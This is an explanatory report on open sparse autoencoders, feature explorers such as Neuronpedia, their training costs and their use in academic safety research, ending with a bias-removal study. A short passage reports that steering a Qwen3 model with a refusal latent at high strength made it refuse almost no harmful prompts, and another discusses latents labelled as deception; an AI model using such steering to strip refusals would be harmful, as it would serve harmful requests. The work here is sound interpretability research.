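# The research value of open sparse autoencoders and feature explorers for academic safety work

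## What sparse autoencoders and feature explorers are, and what has been released

A language model computes with long lists of numbers that nobody designed to be readable. Mechanistic interpretability is the study of what these numbers represent. One of its main tools is the sparse autoencoder (SAE), a small neural network that rewrites a model's internal numbers as a sum of a few directions drawn from a large learned set. Google DeepMind, Alibaba's Qwen team, Goodfire and several academic groups have trained and published SAEs for open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download. Feature explorers are websites that display the learned directions one at a time, so people can look them up without writing code.

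If safety researchers could read what a model represents while it answers, they might catch a deception or explain a strange failure that the answer alone does not reveal. In *Gemma Scope*, Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues (2024) list hopes of this kind as reasons for publishing Google DeepMind's first large set of SAEs. They call SAEs an immature technique and say that the cost of training a full set has kept most groups outside industry from working on it. How much the published sets are worth to those groups depends on what SAEs can and cannot do.

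### Activations, and the trouble with single neurons

A language model splits its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and keeps a vector of numbers for each token. In Gemma 2 2B, a small Google model used in much of this research, each vector has 2,304 entries and passes through 26 layers. Each layer has an attention part, which moves information between tokens, and an MLP (multilayer perceptron), which processes each token's vector separately. Both parts add their output to the vector, and researchers call the running total the residual stream. Earlier layers can pass information to later ones only through this stream. The values at any of these points while the model processes text are called its activations.

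Activation vectors mostly can't be interpreted by finding what increases a single entry, or a single unit inside an MLP, because one neuron often responds to several unrelated contexts. He, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders*, and others in the field call this property polysemanticity. The usual explanation is the superposition hypothesis, which holds that a model represents far more properties than it has neurons by giving each property a direction in the activation space, spread over many neurons. These directions overlap, which does little harm as long as only a few of the properties are present at once, but it means that a single neuron's activation reflects a mixture of properties.

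If that is right, researchers have to find the directions without knowing beforehand which ones matter or how many there are. The idea is still a hypothesis, and Lieberum and colleagues claim only that several lines of evidence point to a "significant fraction" of activations having this structure.

### How a sparse autoencoder works

Write x for the activation vector at one token and one place in the model, with n entries. An SAE has an encoder, which turns x into a much longer vector f(x) with M entries, and a decoder, which tries to rebuild x from f(x):

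f(x) = σ(W_enc x + b_enc)

x̂ = W_dec f(x) + b_dec

Each row of the matrix W_enc acts as a detector. Multiplying the row by x and adding the matching entry of b_enc gives a score for how well x fits that detector, and the function σ then sets most of the scores to zero. Each column of W_dec is a direction in the model's activation space. The decoder multiplies each direction that has a nonzero score by that score, then adds the results and a constant offset, b_dec.

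A detector and its direction together are called a latent, and the whole trained SAE is called a dictionary. Lieberum and colleagues reserve the word "feature" for a property that the model itself represents, which a latent may or may not capture. The distinction matters because much of the literature and most of the websites use "feature" for both.

Training adjusts the weights to make this quantity small:

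loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ‖f(x)‖₀

The first term is the squared difference between the original and the reconstruction. The second adds a penalty of λ for each active (nonzero) latent. This penalty forces the SAE to describe each activation with few latents. Without it, a dictionary with more directions than x has entries could reconstruct x perfectly in many ways, and there would be no reason to expect the SAE to find a readable one.

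SAEs differ mainly in their activation function, σ. The early ones used a ReLU, which sets negative scores to zero, and their loss penalized the sum of the latents' activations instead of the number of active latents. A TopK SAE keeps only the K highest scores, so every token gets the same number of latents. A JumpReLU SAE learns a separate threshold for each latent and drops scores below it, so a complicated token can use more latents than a simple one. Its loss counts the active latents, and this count does not change smoothly with the thresholds, so developers train JumpReLU SAEs with an approximate gradient.

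As a toy example, suppose activations have three entries, the dictionary has five latents, and the activation vector at some token is x = (3.0, 0.2, 1.1). The encoder scores x by its dot product with each latent's direction, both biases are zero, and every latent has a threshold of 0.5.

| Latent | Direction | Score | After the threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1, 0, 0) | 3.0 | 3.0 |
| 2 | (0, 1, 0) | 0.2 | 0 |
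| 3 | (0, 0, 1) | 1.1 | 1.1 |
| 4 | (0, 0.6, −0.8) | −0.76 | 0 |
| 5 | (−0.6, 0, 0.8) | −0.92 | 0 |

Latents 1 and 3 fire. The decoder adds 3.0 × (1, 0, 0) to 1.1 × (0, 0, 1) and gets x̂ = (3.0, 0, 1.1). This leaves an error of 0.2 in the second entry, or 0.04 when squared. With λ = 0.1, the loss is 0.04 + 2 × 0.1 = 0.24. If latent 2 had also fired, the reconstruction would have been perfect but the loss would have been 0.30, so training favours leaving the 0.2 out. The omitted 0.2 may be noise or a faint trace of something the model uses later, and the loss does not distinguish between the two.

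As a more practical check, developers therefore also replace x with x̂ inside the running model and measure how much worse the model becomes at predicting the next token. Lieberum and colleagues found that this consistently hurt prediction more for SAEs on the residual stream than for SAEs on a single attention or MLP output. They attribute this to each sublayer contributing only a small part of the stream, so that even a large error in its output is a small error in what later layers receive.

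Real dictionaries have the same structure but are larger. One dictionary for layer 25 of Gemma 2 2B has 16,384 latents, of which an average of 116 fire on each token. The widest dictionaries in the suite have about a million latents.

### Transcoders, probes and steering

A transcoder is built like an SAE, but it is trained to produce an MLP's output from the MLP's input. Its latents therefore describe a step of computation, while an SAE's describe a state. *Gemma Scope 2* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2025) explains that this helps because, when the attention patterns are held fixed, the direct connection between a latent in one layer and a latent in a later layer is linear, so researchers can calculate how much the earlier latent contributed to the later one. Chains of such contributions are called circuits. For properties that seem to spread over several layers, there are cross-layer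 transcoders, which model many MLPs at once, and crosscoders, which reconstruct the activations of several layers together.

To train a linear probe, a researcher collects labelled examples (such as honest and dishonest answers), records the model's activations on them, and fits a simple classifier that takes a weighted sum of the activation entries. This produces one direction, which separates the labelled categories. Probes take little compute, but the researcher has to know what to look for and have examples of it. SAE training uses no labels and produces thousands of directions, but it doesn't show what any of them means.

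Steering means changing a model's output by editing its activations while it runs. The common recipe, which Alibaba's Qwen team sets out in *Qwen-Scope* (2026), adds a multiple of a latent's direction d to the activation h:

h′ = h + αd

A positive α strengthens what the latent represents, and a negative α suppresses it. In the toy case, steering latent 3 with α = 2 turns x into (3.0, 0.2, 3.1). The unexplained 0.2 remains because steering edits the activation rather than its reconstruction.

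In one example from the Qwen team, a Qwen3 model given an English prompt slipped into Chinese halfway through its reply. The team ranked the latents by how strongly they fired on the faulty text, found one that tracked Chinese, and suppressed it, after which the model answered in English. Researchers commonly find such a latent by comparing average activations on texts with and without some property, or by searching the labels that another language model has written for the latents. Google DeepMind's *Gemma Scope 2* (2025), the public announcement of the company's second suite, opens with an example in which a model replies that it has no personal preferences until the developers activate a "pirate" set of latents, after which it replies that it loves plunder.

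The effect of steering with a latent depends on the strength used. Goodfire's *Under the Hood of a Reasoning Model* describes the usual pattern with a latent for dogs: as its strength increases, the output becomes more and more about dogs and finally makes no sense. He et al. measured a case closer to safety, steering the 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 chat model with a latent that had fired on refusals. The latent affected refusal, but imprecisely. On XSTest, a set of harmful prompts and harmless ones that may look harmful, steering raised the refusal rate from 68.5% to 95.0% on harmful prompts, but also from 3.2% to 51.6% on harmless ones. At higher strengths, the model refused almost none of the harmful prompts.

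Steering does not require an SAE, because d can come from any source. For example, it can be the difference between the model's average activations on two sets of prompts, a method He and colleagues used to choose which layer to search for their latent.

### Looking latents up: Neuronpedia and SAELens

The best-known feature explorer is Neuronpedia, which Johnny Lin started in the summer of 2023 as a reference for the neurons of GPT-2 Small, an early OpenAI model. Lin (2025), in *Neuronpedia is Now Open Source*, recalls that it was for a while an online game in which players submitted more than 10,000 explanations of neurons. In early 2024 he replaced the game with a tool for researchers. He published the site's code and more than four terabytes of data in March 2025, so a group can now run its own copy with its own dictionaries.

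Each latent has its own page on Neuronpedia. The page for latent 1 in the layer-25 dictionary for Gemma 2 2B begins with two labels, which are short descriptions written by language models. GPT-4o mini produced "numeric values and references to measurements or levels", and the newer GPT-4.1 mini produced "asterisk marks". The page also lists the output tokens that the latent's direction promotes most. Nearly all of them are asterisks, alone or joined to a bracket or a comma, which favours the second label. The page gives the latent's density as 0.024%, so it fires on about one token in 4,000. Neuronpedia computes such figures from 36,864 passages of 128 tokens each, taken from a public text collection.

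The main part of a typical page is a list of top-activating texts, the passages on which the latent fires most strongly. Visitors can type a sentence into a test box to see whether the latent fires on it. Through a steering box, they can also run the model with the latent turned up or down by an amount they choose.

The two labels probably differ because the labelling models worked from different evidence. According to Neuronpedia's documentation, the site labelled many latents by showing GPT-3.5 Turbo or GPT-4 the top activations and asking for an explanation. The method behind "asterisk marks" provides more evidence, which Neuronpedia lists as 24 tokens of context around the strongest activation, the token that caused it, and the ten output tokens that the latent promotes most. A label is therefore a guess from a small sample, and its quality varies. How far to rely on labels is a question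 for replication studies. In one of the clearest examples, a latent in Gemma 2 2B has a label about San Francisco and San Diego, and the tokens it promotes most include several spellings of "San". Another latent, in layer 16 of the same model, fires on one token in 95 and has three labels with little in common: academic and professional actions, tokens after common verbs, and a mix of topics that includes making money.

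Labels like those Neuronpedia gives for latent 5593 in layer 9 of the Gemma 2 9B chat model draw attention in safety work. The labels from three labelling models all relate the latent to deception and trickery, but they describe only the text it fires on. A researcher would have to test whether it also fires when the model itself misleads someone.

An explorer is enough to form a hunch about a latent, but measuring anything on one's own texts takes a library such as SAELens, which is free and written in Python. One command downloads a published SAE, a second encodes activations into latents, and a third decodes the latents back into activations. A researcher who feeds in the activations for a 128-token passage from Gemma 2 2B gets 128 rows of 16,384 numbers, nearly all zero, and can then count, compare or edit them. SAELens works with activations from any PyTorch model and can also train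 new SAEs.

### What has been released

Google DeepMind announced Gemma Scope on 31 July 2024. Its main release has more than 400 SAEs, or over 2,000 counting versions that differ only in sparsity, covering every layer of two models. Fudan University's OpenMOSS team followed in October with *Llama Scope* (2024), which has 256 SAEs for Llama-3.1-8B. SAEs for GPT-2 Small from OpenAI and others are still available on Neuronpedia.

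Goodfire released SAEs for larger models, covering one layer of each. Its *Announcing Open-Source SAEs for Llama 3.3 70B and Llama 3.1 8B* appeared in January 2025. Later that year, the company published two SAEs for DeepSeek R1, a reasoning model with 671 billion parameters, one trained on general reasoning and one on mathematics. Few academic groups can run a model of that size, so, according to Goodfire's *DeepSeek-R1-SAE-l37*, the company also uploaded databases of the texts that activate each latent most, which researchers can read without the hardware to run the model.

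| Release | Date | Models | Layers | Training text | Licence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's GPT-2 dictionaries | 2024 | GPT-2 Small | All 12 | – | – |
| Gemma Scope, Lieberum and colleagues | July 2024 | Gemma 2 2B, 9B, 27B (base); 9B (chat) | All for 2B and 9B base; three each for the others | Same kind as Gemma 1's pretraining text | CC-BY-4.0 |
| *Llama Scope* | Oct 2024 | Llama 3.1 8B (base) | All | SlimPajama (public) | – |
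| Llama 3.3 SAE, Goodfire | Jan 2025 | Llama 3.3 70B (chat) | Layer 50 | LMSYS-Chat-1M (public chats) | Llama 3.3 Community License |
| R1 SAEs, Goodfire | 2025 | DeepSeek R1 | Layer 37 | Goodfire's reasoning set; OpenR1-Math | – |
| Gemma Scope 2, McDougall and colleagues | Dec 2025 | Gemma 3, 270M to 27B (base and chat) | All, with transcoders | Same kind as Gemma 3's pretraining text; chats | CC-BY-4.0 |
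| *Qwen-Scope* | May 2026 | Seven Qwen3 and Qwen3.5 models, 1.7B to 35B | All, residual stream only | In-house pretraining data | – |
| Qwen3-Instruct SAE, He and colleagues | June 2026 | Qwen3 1.7B, 4B, 8B (chat) | All for 1.7B and 4B; 0–8 for 8B | FineWeb-Edu (public) | – |

Some of the differences in the table are directly relevant to safety research. Most of the early dictionaries describe base models, which have only been pretrained. The behaviour that worries people (refusing, flattering, deceiving a user) occurs mostly in chat models, which are trained further to follow instructions. Gemma Scope 2 has a chat version of every dictionary, while one of the seven models in Qwen-Scope is a chat model.

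He and colleagues point out that the Qwen team trained on proprietary data, as did Google, so outsiders can use those dictionaries but cannot check them by retraining on the same text. He and colleagues trained their own suite on public text, but as of June 2026 they had only promised to release its code and weights in "the coming months".

According to the model card for *Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct-SAE-l50*, Goodfire removed toxic features before releasing the SAE, and safety researchers who want them must write to the company and ask. Those features are presumably among the first that such researchers would examine.

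Individuals have since filled gaps. By October 2026 Neuronpedia listed SAEs by David Chanin for Gemma 4, Qwen 3.5 and the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3, by Bartosz Cywinski for the 32-billion-parameter Olmo 3, and by Andy Arditi for gpt-oss, OpenAI's open-weight model. The top entries on the same list were newer methods from Anthropic that are not SAEs, including one that translates activations into sentences. Google DeepMind's *Announcing Gemma Scope 2* mentions that the company's interpretability team had already given fundamental research on SAEs a lower priority, and presents the suite as a tool that others may still find useful.

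None of these dictionaries describes a closed model, one that people can reach only through its developer's service. Developers do train dictionaries on their own closed models. Anthropic's *Golden Gate Claude* describes how the company found a Golden Gate Bridge feature inside Claude 3 Sonnet and turned it up until the model's replies began to centre on the bridge. Anthropic did not release the dictionary.

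The value of the open releases to academic safety work therefore depends on three questions. The first is how much money and labour a published dictionary saves a group that would otherwise have to train its own. The second is what researchers have learned from these dictionaries about behaviour that matters for safety, and whether they would have learned the same from a probe or some other simple method. The third is whether a finding about Gemma or Qwen holds for Claude, GPT or Gemini, whose internals nobody outside the company can inspect.

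## What the releases cost to make and how widely they are used

Google used more compute on Gemma Scope than a typical university project could use in years. Most groups that download a dictionary probably save less than that, because they need only one or a few layers of one model, and many would have chosen another method rather than train the dictionary themselves. The saving is largest for work that needs dictionaries at every layer of a model with several billion parameters.

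### The makers' figures

Lieberum and colleagues trained the narrowest Gemma Scope dictionaries (16,384 latents) on 4 billion tokens each, the widest (about a million latents) on 16 billion, and those in between on 8 billion. The Gemma Scope paper reports that the whole effort used over 20% of GPT-3's training compute and saved about 20 pebibytes (22.5 petabytes) of activations to disk. In the public announcement, Lieberum and colleagues give the compute as about 15% of what was used to train Gemma 2 9B. That percentage excludes the compute used to generate the "distillation labels", the predictions of a larger model that Gemma 2 9B learned to imitate.

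For Gemma Scope 2, McDougall and colleagues report storing about 110 petabytes of data, nearly five times as much as for the first suite, and training over 1 trillion parameters, up from hundreds of billions. Dictionaries that span several layers added to the difficulty. A cross-layer transcoder reads from each layer and writes to that layer and all later ones, with a separate block of decoder weights for each pair of layers it connects. In a model with 26 layers, one ordinary transcoder per layer requires 26 blocks in total, while a cross-layer transcoder requires 351. McDougall and colleagues used code that skips inactive latents to keep the compute roughly proportional to the number of layers, but they still had to split the weights across many chips. They trained cross-layer transcoders only for the two smallest Gemma 3 models.

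They also avoided starting from random weights where they could. They initialized the multi-layer dictionaries by combining trained single-layer ones, and the chat-model dictionaries by copying those for the base models, which made training converge faster. Anyone who downloads a published dictionary can likewise use it as the starting point for training one on a fine-tuned version of the same model.

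According to Alibaba Cloud, the Qwen team trained the 14 sets of SAEs in Qwen-Scope on only 0.5 billion tokens, a sixteenth of the 8 billion used for most Gemma Scope dictionaries. The company describes this as enough for broad coverage and stable training. Rare properties are the most likely to be captured poorly, because something that occurs once in a million tokens appears about 500 times in 0.5 billion tokens, compared with about 8,000 times in 8 billion.

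He and colleagues, most of whom work at Alibaba, used 14 GPUs for their smaller Qwen3 suite. They skipped most layers of the 8-billion-parameter model and describe training a full suite as "highly resource-intensive".

### The cost of one dictionary

Lieberum and colleagues give the time for a single training step. With a dictionary of 131,072 latents, eight of Google's TPUv3 chips processed a batch of 4,096 activation vectors in 45 milliseconds. For 8 billion tokens, that makes:

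8,000,000,000 ÷ 4,096 ≈ 1.95 million steps

1.95 million × 0.045 seconds ≈ 88,000 seconds ≈ 24 hours

One day on eight chips is not much. The storage is more awkward. A residual-stream vector in Gemma 2 9B has 3,584 entries, and Google stored each entry in four bytes:

8,000,000,000 × 3,584 × 4 bytes ≈ 115 terabytes ≈ 104 tebibytes (TiB)

Lieberum and colleagues round the 115 terabytes to 100 TiB for each layer and site. A site is one of the three places in a layer where they trained dictionaries. The disks have to deliver about 1.2 GiB per second to get all of it to the chips within the 24 hours, which agrees with the paper's statement that a single SAE needs more than 1 GiB per second. The finished dictionary has about 940 million weights and fits in a file of less than 4 gigabytes, so researchers can download it without handling the 115 terabytes.

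A group without such disks can run the language model alongside the training and throw each batch of activations away after use. The price is extra computation, which can be estimated in floating-point operations (FLOP), single additions or multiplications. Running a language model takes about 2 FLOP per parameter per token, and training a network takes about 6. If the dictionary sits halfway through Gemma 2 9B, only half the model has to run:

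activations: 2 × 4.5 billion × 8 billion ≈ 7.2 × 10¹⁹ FLOP

dictionary: 6 × 0.94 billion × 8 billion ≈ 4.5 × 10¹⁹ FLOP

Producing the activations therefore costs more than learning from them. Google avoided repeating this expense by training many dictionaries on the same stored activations. Lieberum and colleagues calculate that keeping activations on disk for 10 to 100 days is typically at least ten times cheaper than regenerating them. A group that wants only one dictionary saves little this way.

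*$100K or 100 Days* (Khandelwal, Yun and colleagues, 2024) lists the maximum speed of the A100, a data-centre GPU common in universities, as 310 trillion 16-bit operations per second. No real program reaches the maximum. Lieberum and colleagues reached 50.8% of their TPUs' maximum speed, and assuming half for the A100 gives 155 trillion operations per second. At that speed, the activations and the dictionary together take about 210 GPU-hours, or a little over two days on four A100s.

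### The cost of the whole suite

Google published the suite's compute only as a share of other models' training, so turning it into GPU-hours takes some assumptions. OpenAI trained GPT-3, which has 175 billion parameters, on about 300 billion tokens. At 6 FLOP per parameter per token:

GPT-3: 6 × 175 billion × 300 billion ≈ 3.15 × 10²³ FLOP, of which 20% is 6.3 × 10²² FLOP

Google trained Gemma 2 9B on 8 trillion tokens, which allows a check against the other published share:

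Gemma 2 9B: 6 × 9 billion × 8 trillion ≈ 4.3 × 10²³ FLOP, of which 15% is 6.5 × 10²² FLOP

The two results differ by about 3%, so the paper and the announcement describe the same amount of work. Gemma 2 9B has 42 layers with three sites each, making 126 places for a dictionary, and the suite has about five sparsity levels for each combination of place and width. Multiplying 126 by 5 and by the 4.5 × 10¹⁹ FLOP from the single example gives 2.8 × 10²² FLOP, so on these assumptions, nearly half the compute went to one width in this model.

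An A100 running at 155 trillion operations per second would take about 113,000 hours to perform the suite's 6.3 × 10²² FLOP. A server with eight A100s would take 1.6 years, running without interruption. Khandelwal and colleagues estimate that such a server costs just under $200,000 to buy, or about $650,000 to reserve from Amazon for five years, which is $1.86 per GPU-hour. At that hourly rate, the suite would cost about $210,000 and the single dictionary about $390.

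The weakest assumption is the 50% efficiency. Khandelwal and colleagues compared estimated and measured training times for small language models and found that training with ordinary, untuned code took six times as long as estimates that assumed full speed. At that efficiency, the 1.6 years would become almost five. Newer hardware would shorten training. The same team estimated that training the 1-billion-parameter model Pythia-1B takes 18 days on four A100s and 8 days on four H100s, the next generation. A similar speedup would cut the suite's training time from 1.6 years to about nine months on eight H100s.

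These figures also leave out disks, staff and failed runs. Holding 20 PiB takes more than 1,100 hard drives of 20 terabytes each, which few universities would set aside for one project.

### What academic groups have

Khandelwal and colleagues surveyed 50 academic researchers at 35 institutions in April 2024, about 60% of them PhD students. The typical respondent could use four GPUs for days at a time. Better-equipped respondents could use four for weeks, or 8 to 16 for days. About 85% had no budget for cloud computing and depended on their institution's hardware, and one of them reported waiting up to two or three days for a turn. A professor at an American liberal arts college had four desktop graphics cards in one machine and no cluster.

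The sample is small, and the team recruited it through Twitter, Slack and word of mouth. A larger study found the same typical figure. In *The Role of Computing Resources in Publishing Foundation Model Research*, Hao, Huang and colleagues (2025) collected papers on large pretrained models that major conferences accepted between 2022 and 2024, and surveyed 229 first authors, most of them academics. The median accepted paper used four GPUs, while the mean was 46 because a few projects used far more. Only about a sixth of the papers stated how many GPUs they used. Where Hao and colleagues could compare a paper with its author's answer, 46% of the authors had used more than the paper reported, often for experiments they left out.

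There is little sign that this has changed much since. *Who Gets to Do Computing Research?* (Allen and Taufer, 2026) still relies on the 2024 survey to describe academic access to GPUs. It does report some public help for American researchers, including a pilot of the National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource that supported about 900 research teams and educators in two and a half years. But the strongest research universities accounted for about 71% of users of the older national computing resources between 2014 and 2023.

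The median project in the survey by Hao and colleagues lasted 123 days. Four GPUs running continuously for that long provide about 11,800 GPU-hours, a generous upper limit for an ordinary academic project. The table compares that limit with the compute needed for five things a group might want to train. Each row is an estimate for one successful run on A100s at half their maximum speed, with no stored activations. Rows that cover many layers are for training all the dictionaries during the same pass through the model, and every row except the last is for one sparsity level.

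| What the group trains | Tokens | A100-hours | Time on four A100s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Residual-stream SAEs with 16,384 latents, every layer of Gemma 2 2B | 4 billion | 120 | 1.3 days |
| One SAE with 131,072 latents, middle layer of Gemma 2 9B | 8 billion | 210 | 2.2 days |
| SAEs with 131,072 latents, every layer and site of Gemma 2 9B | 8 billion | 10,400 | 109 days |
| Transcoders with 262,144 latents, every layer of Gemma 3 27B | 8 billion (assumed) | 15,800 | 165 days |
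| All of Gemma Scope | 4–16 billion | 113,000 | 3.2 years |

The typical respondent could easily make the single dictionary, which would use about 2% of the project's ceiling. They could also make narrow dictionaries for every layer of a small model, although this would probably take more chip time than the table shows. Lieberum and colleagues found that with small dictionaries, the chips spend more time idle, waiting for data, than computing. Full coverage of Gemma 2 9B would use nearly all of the project's ceiling before the group had studied anything. Memory is already a constraint with Gemma 3 27B, whose weights alone take 54 gigabytes in 16-bit form, leaving little room for dictionaries on an 80-gigabyte card. Splitting the work over several machines is often impossible, since 41% of the respondents to Khandelwal and colleagues' survey had a cluster that did not support it.

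Using a finished dictionary costs much less than making one. Gemma 2 2B takes about 5 gigabytes in 16-bit form, and one of its 16,384-latent dictionaries takes about 0.3 gigabytes. Both fit on a 24-gigabyte desktop graphics card, which cost $1,300 in 2024. The professor with four such cards could run most studies of Gemma 2 2B that need only a few dictionaries.

### How many people use them

The available counts measure use only indirectly. The most careful comes from a literature survey of work up to 12 October 2026. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues, 2026) included 138 of 194 distinct candidate studies. Safety and alignment was the main topic of 17 (two from 2024, six from 2025 and nine from 2026). Another 61, almost half of the included studies, were mainly about the tool itself, either how to design dictionaries or how to interpret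 and evaluate latents.

Lamsiyah and colleagues warn against reading their counts as a growth curve or as a picture of the whole field. They note that many studies that edit models or build systems used an existing dictionary, but their total also includes studies whose authors trained their own, so it overstates the use of published ones. It probably also misses a good deal of safety work, because they searched academic databases and safety researchers publish many results as posts on the Alignment Forum, including several that McDougall and colleagues cite.

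Citations are a poor measure of how widely the releases are used, because a paper can cite a release without using its dictionaries. He and colleagues, for example, cite Gemma Scope, Llama Scope and Qwen-Scope and closely follow Gemma Scope's training recipe, but they trained their own dictionaries. Their citations show that a detailed technical report helps the next team that trains a suite, even when the release doesn't spare that team the work of training.

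Download counts also have gaps. Hugging Face, the website that hosts the weights, does not track downloads for the McDougall and colleagues landing page, which only links to the separate repositories that hold the dictionaries. Where downloads are tracked, a high count may not mean many researchers use the release, because a single script can fetch the same file every night.

Neuronpedia mostly publishes figures about what it holds, not how much it is used. For example, the post list on its blog, *The Residual Stream*, includes a count of more than 36,000 attention heads across 37 models as of June 2026. The list also gives a rough idea of where interest has moved. The titles of all seven posts from January to October 2026 lead with newer tools rather than SAEs, although circuit tracing, which came first in the April title, commonly relies on transcoders.

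Use in teaching is even harder to count. Lieberum and colleagues published a tutorial with the first suite, and McDougall and colleagues adapted it for the second, but students who learn interpretability from the tutorial may never publish anything that mentions it.

Google's own evidence of use is a short list of examples in its announcement of the second suite, where McDougall and colleagues credit the first with enabling research on hallucination, on finding secret information stored in a model, and on training safer models. A company presenting its own product will pick its best cases, so the list is weak evidence of typical use. Together, these sources indicate that at least dozens of research groups have worked with SAEs, some of them on safety, but nobody can say precisely how many relied on the published ones.

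### From cost to saving

Multiplying the compute needed to train a suite by the number of groups that use it greatly overstates the compute saved by its release. If 100 groups use Gemma Scope, the calculation gives a saving of 11.3 million GPU-hours, at 113,000 per group, but hardly any of those groups would have trained the whole suite.

The makers' advice supports this. On the download page for one of the Gemma 3 chat models, McDougall and colleagues recommend the dictionaries for four of the model's layers to everyone who isn't doing "full circuit-style analysis". A researcher who wants to steer refusal or look for a latent related to deception can usually work at one of these layers. Without the release, that researcher would have needed one dictionary or a few, at one sparsity level.

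A better estimate accounts for how likely each group was to train its own dictionaries and what the smallest sufficient training run would have cost.

saving = sum over all groups of (chance of training their own × cost of the smallest sufficient run)

Suppose, purely for illustration, that 90 of the 100 groups need one dictionary for Gemma 2 9B and 10 need every layer and site. If all 100 groups would otherwise have trained what they needed, the saving is 90 × 210 + 10 × 10,400, or about 123,000 GPU-hours. That is about 1% of the first estimate and only slightly more than Google spent. If only half of the 90 and one of the 10 would have done so, the saving drops to about 20,000 GPU-hours, more than half of it from the one group that needed full coverage.

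The release moves the cost of compute from universities to Google, which could pay it more easily. By these figures, it hardly reduces the world's total use of compute. The shift still matters a great deal because 85% of surveyed academics have no cloud budget.

The formula also assigns no saving to a group that would never have trained a dictionary, even if that group used the release to write a good paper. The benefit in that case is the paper, and the cost of training doesn't measure its quality. A suite that took $210,000 of compute could lead to safety findings worth much more than that, or to none, so its research value can be judged only from the studies that used it.

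GPU-hours also leave out labour, which may matter more than compute for the 90 groups. Lieberum and colleagues had to build a system of servers that shared disk reads between training jobs and handled jobs that crashed or fell behind. They also ran sweeps over several layers to choose a setting called the bandwidth. If it is too small, the thresholds don't train at all, and if it is too large, the dictionary reconstructs activations poorly. Training one dictionary doesn't require the servers, but somebody still has to find settings that work and check the result. If that takes a student a month, it takes up a quarter of the length of the median project in the survey by Hao and colleagues, while the computing takes two days. The month is a guess, and the time needed will shrink as libraries such as SAELens make training more routine.

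Several developments reduce the saving further. Lamsiyah and colleagues describe methods that transfer a trained dictionary from one layer to another, or share one dictionary among a group of layers, but caution that researchers still have to establish what these methods preserve. Training on as little text as Alibaba did would cut the 210 GPU-hours to about 13, if the result is good enough for the purpose.

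Without Google's Gemma Scope, some groups would have waited three months and used Fudan University's Llama Scope to study Llama, rather than train their own autoencoders. Llama Scope also shows that at least one university can achieve full coverage of an 8-billion-parameter model, even if most cannot.

Many questions don't require an SAE. Lamsiyah and colleagues advise researchers who already know what they want to predict to start with a well-tuned linear probe, and those who want to control a model's output to first try directions taken straight from its activations. They see more reason to use an SAE when a reusable set of latents helps with discovery or with comparisons across many questions. The cost of training is less of a reason to avoid an SAE when one can be downloaded for free. A researcher still has to find the right latent and test what it does, and a probe may need less of that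 work. Direct comparisons are needed to show whether the probe performs as well.

Circuit analysis has no comparably easy workaround. A researcher who wants to trace how a model turns a request into a refusal has to follow contributions from layer to layer, and a missing dictionary leaves a gap. For a 2-billion-parameter model, a determined group could train narrow transcoders for all the layers within days. For the 27-billion-parameter model, this would take four A100s more than five months, even if the memory problem could be solved. Cross-layer transcoders are more demanding still, which led Google to stop at models with 1 billion parameters. Sharing dictionaries between layers would reduce the training needed, but it could blur the differences between layers that circuit analysis tries to measure. The release therefore gives groups that study circuits in the larger Gemma models something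 they could hardly have produced themselves, which is true of few other groups.

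## Exploratory studies with released dictionaries

A dictionary should be most useful to researchers who have noticed a behaviour but do not know what inside the model produces it. They look for latents that are active when the behaviour occurs, guess what those latents do, and then edit them to see whether the behaviour changes. One group used this method to find latents in Gemma that track whether the model recognises a name.

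### Removing gender from a profession classifier

In *Sparse Feature Circuits*, Marks, Rager and colleagues (2025) trained classifiers to tell professors from nurses by their biographies, using only male professors and female nurses. A classifier can do well on such data by detecting gender and ignoring profession. The usual remedies need labelled examples that break this pattern, such as male nurses. Marks and colleagues wanted a method that works without such examples, and they cite a concern that advanced AI systems will raise the same problem. If human approval and good behaviour always coincide in the training data, we can't tell from the data which of the two a model has learned.

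Their method, SHIFT (Sparse Human-interpretable Feature Trimming), starts from a trained classifier, in this case a linear layer on top of a language model's activations. It has four steps:

1. Run the labelled biographies through the model, estimate how much each latent affects the classifier's answers, and keep the latents whose effect exceeds a threshold.
2. Look up each of these latents on Neuronpedia and judge whether it has anything to do with profession.
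3. Set the irrelevant latents to zero whenever the model runs.
4. Train the linear layer again on the same biased biographies, using the edited activations.

The effect in step 1 is the change in some score m, such as the log-probability of the correct profession, when a latent's activation a drops to zero. Measuring it directly would take a separate run for every latent, so Marks and colleagues estimate it from the gradient:

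effect ≈ (∂m/∂a) × (0 − a)

If a latent has an activation of 2.0 and a metric m rises by 0.3 for each unit of activation, removing the latent should lower m by about 0.6. One backward pass through the network gives the gradients needed to estimate this effect for many latents at once. These estimates are too low in the earliest layers, so the researchers averaged the gradient over ten points between zero and the actual activation.

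In Pythia-70M, a very small research model, the researchers rejected 55 of the 67 latents that passed the threshold. In Gemma 2 2B, they rejected 43 of 46. Some of the rejected latents promote words associated with women in women's biographies. The table gives accuracy in percent on a test set with equal numbers of male and female professors and nurses.

| Classifier | Pythia: profession | Pythia: gender | Pythia: worst group | Gemma: profession | Gemma: gender | Gemma: worst group |
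|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before SHIFT | 61.9 | 87.4 | 24.4 | 67.7 | 81.9 | 18.2 |
| Random latents removed | 61.8 | 87.5 | 24.4 | 67.3 | 82.3 | 18.0 |
| SHIFT without retraining | 88.5 | 54.0 | 76.0 | 76.0 | 51.5 | 50.0 |
| SHIFT with retraining | 93.1 | 52.0 | 89.0 | 95.0 | 52.4 | 92.9 |
| Trained on balanced data | 93.0 | 49.4 | 91.9 | 95.0 | 50.6 | 93.1 |

The gender columns show how often the classifier's answer matches the person's gender, so 50% means it has stopped using gender. The worst group is the one of the four that the classifier gets wrong most often. With retraining, SHIFT did about as well as training on balanced data, although the classifier's labelled examples included no male nurses or female professors. Removing the latents from Gemma also damaged its information about profession, but retraining restored the accuracy without restoring the gender bias.

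The same procedure failed with neurons because Marks and colleagues could interpret hardly any of them. They then used the balanced labels to pick the 43 neurons in Gemma that mattered most for gender. Removing these neurons lowered profession accuracy from 67.7% to 65.1% because they also carried information about profession.

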